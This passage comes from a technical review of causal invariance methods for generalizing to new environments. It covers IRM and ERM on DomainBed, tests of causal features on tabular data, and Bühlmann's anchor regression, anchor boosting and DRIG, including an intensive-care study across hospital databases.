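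Their experiments agreed with the theory. They compared IRM and ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better on the three in which the color was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. Neither method was clearly better on the fourth, which had a covariate shift.

These results support the IRM objective and its gradient form, but only for linear and polynomial models with many environments. They assume on the order of nᵖ environments, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial. For a quadratic model with ten inputs, that is on the order of 100. The analysis is therefore compatible with Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem. It also avoids their nonlinear counterexample, because no single polynomial can follow one rule exactly near the training data and a different rule elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues point out that the counterexample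 needs environments that barely overlap. They also report a related argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when environments overlap substantially.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), two of IRM's four authors, then tested it against other methods on equal terms. Earlier studies of domain generalization had used different networks, data sets and tuning, which made their results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with 14 algorithms and seven image data sets. Two of these, Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST with rotated digits, are artificial. The other five contain real images, such as wild animals photographed in different places, or the same objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

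In each run they hid one environment and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total. For the real images, every algorithm started from the same large pretrained network, ResNet-50.

Someone also has to choose among the 20 settings, and in real use there are no data from the new environment to guide the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing, each based on accuracy: on images set aside from the training environments, on a whole training environment set aside, and on the test environment itself. They included the last as a reference and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

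| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all seven sets | IRM, all seven sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from training environments | 66.6% | 65.4% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| A left-out training environment | 63.2% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| The test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

ERM had the higher average each time. Under the first method, most of the gap came from one data set, DomainNet, on which IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. Over the other six, IRM averaged 70.6% and ERM 70.9%. The choice of network mattered more than the choice between IRM and ERM. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by nearly four points.

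Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, but their own results include a larger gap. CORAL, a non-causal method that matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, led ERM by 1.8 points when they used a left-out environment to choose settings. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over runs in which each of the three environments is hidden in turn, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9% in the original IRM experiment. They still matter for interpreting that experiment, because IRM's lead of almost ten points appears only when the settings are chosen with test data. When the hidden environment is the one with reversed colors, networks that use color look best on training images set aside for validation, so choosing settings on those images defeats the purpose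 of the penalty. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, and ERM's arbitrarily. The original result therefore shows what IRMv1 can achieve with good settings, which a user without test data might not find.

### Causal features in real data

DomainBed tested algorithms, which can fail simply because they don't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly by choosing the causal features themselves. Their 16 classification tasks used tables of named variables and covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to sort the variables into a strict set of causes, a wider set of "arguably causal" variables and, in five tasks, effects of the target.

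One task is to predict diabetes, with people grouped into environments by race. The strict set has four of the 25 variables: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The wider set of 17 adds variables such as obesity and diet, which can contribute to diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is treated as an effect of diabetes.

Nastl and Hardt trained standard models on each set of variables, and the results were one-sided.

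- Models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the training and the new environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
- In seven tasks, models with only the strict causes did little more than predict the most common answer.
- The loss of accuracy in the new environment was no smaller for causal features, except in one task where the causal model again just predicted the most common answer.
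- Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks where this was possible.

Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM, REx and three related methods. None of these improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied ICP to six tasks, and it returned any causes in only one, consistent with its conservative results in earlier studies. The main finding also held when they removed single variables from the causal sets or tried 500 random subsets of the features per task. The only exceptions came from a task predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill being tested, an obvious cause, improved the results there.

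These results do not refute the theory, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. Their causal sets are approximations that probably lack some causal parents. In two intensive-care tasks, for example, the strict set has five of 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt also measured accuracy on each task under one actual shift, not the worst possible one. In their simulations, causal features became the best choice only under strong shifts, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues had found. The study is evidence against the assumption that ordinary data sets meet the theory's conditions, and Nastl and Hardt argue that it is now up to proponents of causal methods to find real data sets where those methods work.

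*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) explains this result by noting that many of the non-causal features had a stable relation to the target, so using them helped, while several supposedly causal features had a relation that changed between environments. Nastl and Hardt had not checked stability before selecting features. This is a fair criticism of their study as a test of invariance, but it also means that knowing the causes was not enough to find stable predictors in these data. The explanation fits Bühlmann's idea of diluted causality, in which a variable qualifies if it is stable, even if it is not a cause.

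### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct challenge to the negative results by questioning the benchmarks. Accuracy on the line is a pattern across many models in which those that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate in the new environment. If relying on spurious correlations reduced accuracy in the new environment, a model that relied on them would gain accuracy in training and lose it in the test, and the two accuracies would not rise together so closely. Most of the leading benchmarks show the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing spurious correlations, and that ERM's success on them provides little evidence about that benefit.

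An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2024), states that a suitable test requires the spurious correlation to reverse in the new environment or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the preprint of their DomainBed study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already written that Colored MNIST was the only one of their seven data sets in which the environment changed the relation between image and label. In the other six, it probably changed only the images, and IRM has no advantage in that case according to Ahuja and colleagues' analysis.

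In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute the view that accuracy on the line means harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Their method searches a benchmark's test data for coherent groups of examples on which the pattern breaks down. In widely used benchmarks, they found groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Averaging over the whole test set hides these failures. Because the method deliberately looks for such groups, it shows that they exist, but not how often a real new environment would consist mainly of such cases.

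In the 2026 ICLR conference version of the benchmark paper, Salaudeen and colleagues state their conclusion more firmly, calling ERM's strong results "an artifact of misspecified OOD datasets". If they are right, much of the benchmark evidence against invariant learning is weak, but that doesn't show that IRM works. On Colored MNIST, which does contain the right kind of shift, IRM clearly beat ERM only when its settings were chosen on test data, and the theoretical counterexamples don't depend on benchmarks. Research has also moved to the related task of domain adaptation, where some data from the new environment are available during training. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies how much invariance helps with that task when data are limited.

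## What Bühlmann has said and built since the Neyman Lecture, 2018 to 2026

IRM brought invariance to neural networks by learning new features. Bühlmann instead kept existing learning algorithms and added the anchor regression penalty, which discourages errors that an environment label can predict. In the journal version of his lecture, he argued that this could improve essentially any machine-learning method for regression, including random forests and deep neural networks, when the data are heterogeneous. His simulations support the claim in most of the cases he tried and contradict it in one.

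### Anchor boosting

The method, anchor boosting, builds on gradient boosting, a standard technique that improves a prediction through many small corrections. It uses the anchor regression objective but replaces the linear predictor with a flexible function f.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with a prediction of zero for every observation.
2. Compute the errors Y − f, and multiply the part that the anchors predict by γ.
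3. Fit any regression method, called the base learner, to these adjusted errors.
4. Add a fraction of the result, by default a tenth, to f.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop when the objective is at or near its minimum.

If the anchors are hospital labels, the part of each error that they predict is the hospital's mean error. Suppose a hospital's current predictions are 2 too low on average, and the prediction for one of its patients is 3 too low. That patient's error is the hospital's 2 plus a remaining 1. Ordinary boosting fits the next correction to 3. With γ = 7, anchor boosting fits it to 1 + 7 × 2 = 15, so the correction mainly targets the hospital's average error.

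Bühlmann tested the method on artificial data with 300 training observations, ten predictors, a hidden variable and two anchors. One of the anchors also acted on the target directly. The target depended on two of the predictors, either through steps alone or through steps and a linear trend. In the test data he moved the anchors' means from 0 to values scattered around 1 (a moderate shift) or around 10 (a strong one). He fixed γ at 7 and tried two base learners: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a linear regression with a random forest fitted to its residuals. The table shows the change in median error compared with the same learner without anchors.

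| Target depends on | Shift | Random forest | Linear regression plus forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Moderate | 23.2% lower | 23.5% lower |
| Steps | Strong | 28.6% lower | 65.6% lower |
| Steps and linear trend | Moderate | 12.5% lower | 19.5% lower |
| Steps and linear trend | Strong | 100.8% higher | 83.3% lower |

In the last row, anchor boosting doubled the random forest's error. A forest predicts averages of target values from the training data, so it cannot follow a linear trend far beyond those values. Bühlmann attributes the failure to this limitation and recommends the learner with a linear part.

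The 83.3% improvement is less impressive than it looks because it was measured against a poor learner. The same anchor method lowered the median error by only 15.2% compared with an ordinary random forest, which implies that the linear-plus-forest learner without anchors had about five times the error of the ordinary forest. In these data the hidden variable raises the predictors and the target together, so an ordinary linear fit overstates the trend, and a strong shift magnifies the error. Most of the 83.3% improvement came from correcting this error.

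The theory is also weaker than for linear anchor regression. For environment labels and an infinite γ, Bühlmann proved that the mean error stays constant when the anchor changes, if some function achieves this in the training data. The result doesn't cover the spread of the errors or a finite γ. In *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) were cautious about nonlinear models in general, writing that under strong perturbations "it seems hard to go beyond linear extrapolation".

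### Replicability and external validity

In his talks and commentary, Bühlmann said robustness benefits science as well as prediction. He began his 2019 Basel talk, *Causal Regularization for Distributional Robustness and Replicability*, with the replicability crisis, the finding that other researchers cannot reproduce many published results. He suggested that one possible reason is that statistical methods generalize only to data from the same distribution, whereas data from a new study usually have a somewhat different one.

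As a remedy, he proposed the diluted causal coefficients, which anchor regression approaches as γ grows. These coefficients are the same in a new data set as in the old one if the two differ only through shifts of the kind the anchors produce and if a condition that researchers can largely check holds. If anchor regression gives the same coefficients at every value of γ, the least-squares coefficients carry over to the new data set too.

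Bühlmann illustrated this with the activity of 12,948 genes in 13 human tissues, with 300 to 700 samples per tissue. For a randomly chosen target gene, he ranked the other genes by the size of their coefficients in one tissue and counted how many of the top-ranked genes also ranked at the top in another. The overlap was larger with anchor regression than with the lasso, a standard regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. Bühlmann and Ćevid describe a version of this result as "some evidence" of better replicability. Because the result concerns which genes a method selects, it is little evidence about prediction error. For prediction, the Basel slides report "small (≈ 5%) but persistent gains" on public machine-learning data sets and macroeconomic data. Bühlmann added that he was not claiming to find truly causal structure, and he closed by advising his audience to "make heterogeneity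 or non-stationarity your friend".

In October 2020 Bühlmann made a similar case to a wider scientific audience in *Toward causality and improving external validity*, a commentary in PNAS on a method by Bates and co-authors for finding DNA variants that cause a trait. The method uses data from children and their parents. Chance decides which of a parent's variants a child inherits, so inheritance can take the place of a randomized experiment. Researchers cannot intervene on these variants, but Bühlmann argued that knowing the causes is still valuable because a regression on causal variables is more stable across populations. The method therefore "improves external validity", meaning its findings are more likely to hold for new people and studies.

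He inferred this from the theory and offered no data from new populations. He did propose checking finished results with ICP's invariance test, which would use data from other populations to see whether the trait has the same distribution in each, given the variants found.

### The exchange with Didelez and Wager

The journal published the Neyman Lecture with comments by two statisticians, Vanessa Didelez and Stefan Wager. Bühlmann's reply, *Rejoinder* (2020), contains his frankest account of anchor regression's open problems. Didelez had examined what the method does at different values of γ, and Bühlmann conceded that he had "no fully satisfactory proposal yet" for choosing γ, though he offered two suggestions. The right value depends on what the anchors are and how they relate to the other variables.

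- If nothing in the system influences the anchors, set γ to the strength of the future shifts one wants to insure against, relative to those in the training data. Bühlmann and Ćevid give the example of γ = 5, which corresponds to shifts √5, or about 2.2, times as large as those observed.
- Otherwise, leave out one training environment at a time, predict it from the others, and choose the γ with the lowest worst-case error on the environments left out.

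The first suggestion requires knowing the size of future shifts in advance. The second assumes, as Bühlmann points out, that the new environment lies within the range of those already observed. It therefore gives little guidance on shifts stronger than any in the training data, which is where anchor regression offers the most protection.

The best γ for estimating a causal effect may also differ from the best γ for prediction. Anchor regression has the same formula as the K-class estimators, which the econometrician Henri Theil published in 1958 to improve on two-stage least squares. Even with valid instruments, two-stage least squares can have a very large or infinite variance. A large but finite γ reduces this variance but introduces a bias, which is usually slight.

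Didelez also pointed out that robustness depends on the type of intervention. Bühlmann agreed and distinguished shifts from interventions that cut causal links. If a hospital adds 10 milligrams to every dose of a drug, sicker patients still get more, so this is a shift. If it instead gives every patient 50 milligrams, it cuts the link between severity and dose. Anchor regression is designed for shifts. ICP allows many types of intervention, including those that cut links, but none may act directly on the target. Bühlmann advised asking which model is a reasonable approximation for the application at hand.

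Wager compared the invariance approach with the potential outcomes framework, which defines treatment effects by comparing what would happen to the same person with and without treatment. He described that framework as a way to estimate average effects within a study under minimal assumptions. Bühlmann replied that the invariance approach leads naturally to external validity, and that a study is ultimately interesting only if it generalizes to people outside it. He acknowledged that the two approaches coincide only under strong assumptions.

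Wager's example was GAIN, a California welfare-to-work program. Its average effect differed between counties, but the effect on people with given characteristics appeared stable. This can happen if the program helps some groups more than others and the counties have different mixes of people. Bühlmann answered that anchor regression could include such conditional effects, with the county as the anchor and a forest designed for treatment effects as the base learner. The method would use differences between counties to stabilize the estimate, so treatment would not have to be random among people with the same characteristics. He gave no results for this proposal, and he agreed with Wager that "much more should be done" to combine the two ideas.

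### Comments on IRM

Bühlmann did not assess IRM in his 2020 publications. The lecture, the rejoinder, the PNAS commentary and the review with Ćevid do not cite it, although the lecture cites a 2013 paper by Bottou and others on computational advertising. The Basel slides list Bottou's "causal-robust machine learning" as an example of better prediction through causal regularization, but do not name IRM.

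Two of his later joint papers refer to IRM. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends anchor regression to ordered categories and to outcomes known only within a range, such as survival times in an unfinished study. It cites IRM as a source for the term "out-of-distribution generalization". *Distributional regression modeling via generalized additive models for location, scale, and shape* (Marmolejo‐Ramos, Tejo and colleagues, 2022) lists IRM beside Bühlmann's work as a form of regularization toward causality that gives invariance and robustness.

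Two later papers are more critical. In *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb group IRM with several related methods and object that most of them offer no guarantee against shifts of limited size, which are often the ones that matter in applications. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), Londschien, Burger and colleagues, including Bühlmann, observe that research on robustness has had most of its successes on simulated, partly artificial or curated data. They give Colored MNIST as an example and cite the DomainBed comparison among the mixed or negative results from larger studies. Both criticisms concern more than IRM and come from several authors, so neither is Bühlmann's own verdict on IRM.

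### Learning from changes in variance

Shen and colleagues also propose their own method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). Anchor regression learns only from differences in the variables' means. If blood pressure has the same average in two hospitals but varies far more in one, DRIG uses that difference in variation, whereas anchor regression with hospital labels does not.

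DRIG needs a reference environment in which the noise and outside disturbances are weakest. With R⁰ as the risk there, Rᵉ as the risk in environment e, and weights ωᵉ that add up to 1, the method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

R⁰(b) + γ · Σ ωᵉ (Rᵉ(b) − R⁰(b)).

The sum measures how much worse the predictor does, on average, than in the reference environment. The result is least squares on the reference data at γ = 0 and on all the data at γ = 1. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches the causal coefficients if the environments disturb the predictors enough but do not disturb the target or hidden variables.

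One of Shen and colleagues' examples has a single predictor. In the reference environment, X = ε_X and Y = 2X + ε_Y, where both noise terms have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. In the other environment, a disturbance with mean 0.5 and variance 1 is added to X. Its mean square is 1.25, of which the mean contributes only 0.25. If d is the amount by which b exceeds the causal value of 2, the risk is 1 − d + d² in the reference environment and 1.25d² higher in the other. With equal weights, DRIG therefore minimizes

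1 − d + d² + 0.625γd²,

which gives d = 1/(2 + 1.25γ). The table compares the resulting risks for new disturbances of different mean squares.

| Predictor | b | Risk with no disturbance | Risk at mean square 3.125 | Risk at mean square 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all data | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
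| Causal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shen and colleagues proved that DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk over a set of new disturbances whose size grows with γ. In this example with γ = 5, the set contains disturbances to X with a mean square of up to 3.125.

Anchor regression could reach the same coefficient here with γ = 21, so with one predictor DRIG's advantage is only stronger protection. The advantage is larger with many predictors because, given two environments, anchor regression protects against disturbances in at most two directions, while DRIG can protect against all directions if the second environment disturbs every variable. But the guarantee is for linear models, and choosing γ remains a problem because users without data from the new environment must rely on their knowledge of the field.

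### The intensive-care study

Londschien and colleagues tested anchor methods on real shifts between hospitals, using data from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. They predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and the blood levels of lactate 4 hours ahead and creatinine (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead.

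The researchers had six core databases, and to test on one they trained on the other five. They kept three less similar databases for testing only: a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections. They used the database label as the anchor.

They also rebuilt anchor boosting using decision trees. After growing each tree, their version recalculates that tree's predicted values to minimize the anchor objective directly. Bühlmann's 2020 algorithm lacked this step, which was crucial at large γ. The new version also handles yes-or-no outcomes.

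The results were not positive everywhere. For creatinine, anchor boosting lowered the mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in the children's hospital, while linear anchor regression lowered it by 1% to 3% in three databases. For kidney injury, a standard score for predicting rare events improved by about 1% in some databases and 4% in the children's hospital.

To judge whether such small gains matter, the researchers asked how many local patients a model trained only on local data would need to match the external model. In the best cases, the anchor penalty about doubled this number. They conclude that the penalty helps most in the least similar databases. This is true of the raw errors but less clear when the gains are measured in patients, because the children's hospital then showed a relatively small gain.

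These gains also depend on a good choice of γ, and both of Bühlmann's suggestions from 2020 for choosing it had problems. Leaving out one database at a time usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. The researchers minimized the average error because some databases are harder to predict than others, and a worst-case comparison would not separate that difficulty from shift. The other suggestion was to set γ by the expected strength of the shift. But in the linear models, making the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger made the best γ about ten times smaller, so γ no longer measured the shift alone.

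The method was less sensitive to the choice of anchor. Staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition influences the codes, which violates the theory's assumptions. Using them as anchors still improved some predictions.

Londschien and colleagues call the performance without local data "rather poor" and recommend using local data where possible. They distinguish three situations.

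1. With very few local patients, the external model works best unchanged.
2. With more, it is best to adapt the external model. For boosting, this means keeping the structure of the trees and updating their predicted values with local data.
3. With many, a model trained only on local data is best, and the external data add nothing.

The boundaries vary by hospital and task. For five of the six core databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Some of these boundaries are extrapolated beyond the number of patients available. For lactate and creatinine in the children's hospital, the external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

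Burger and co-authors, including Bühlmann, got similar values by relying on scale instead of a causal penalty. They trained a large general-purpose model on intensive-care data. Without any local data, it performed as well as a model trained on data from several thousand local patients.
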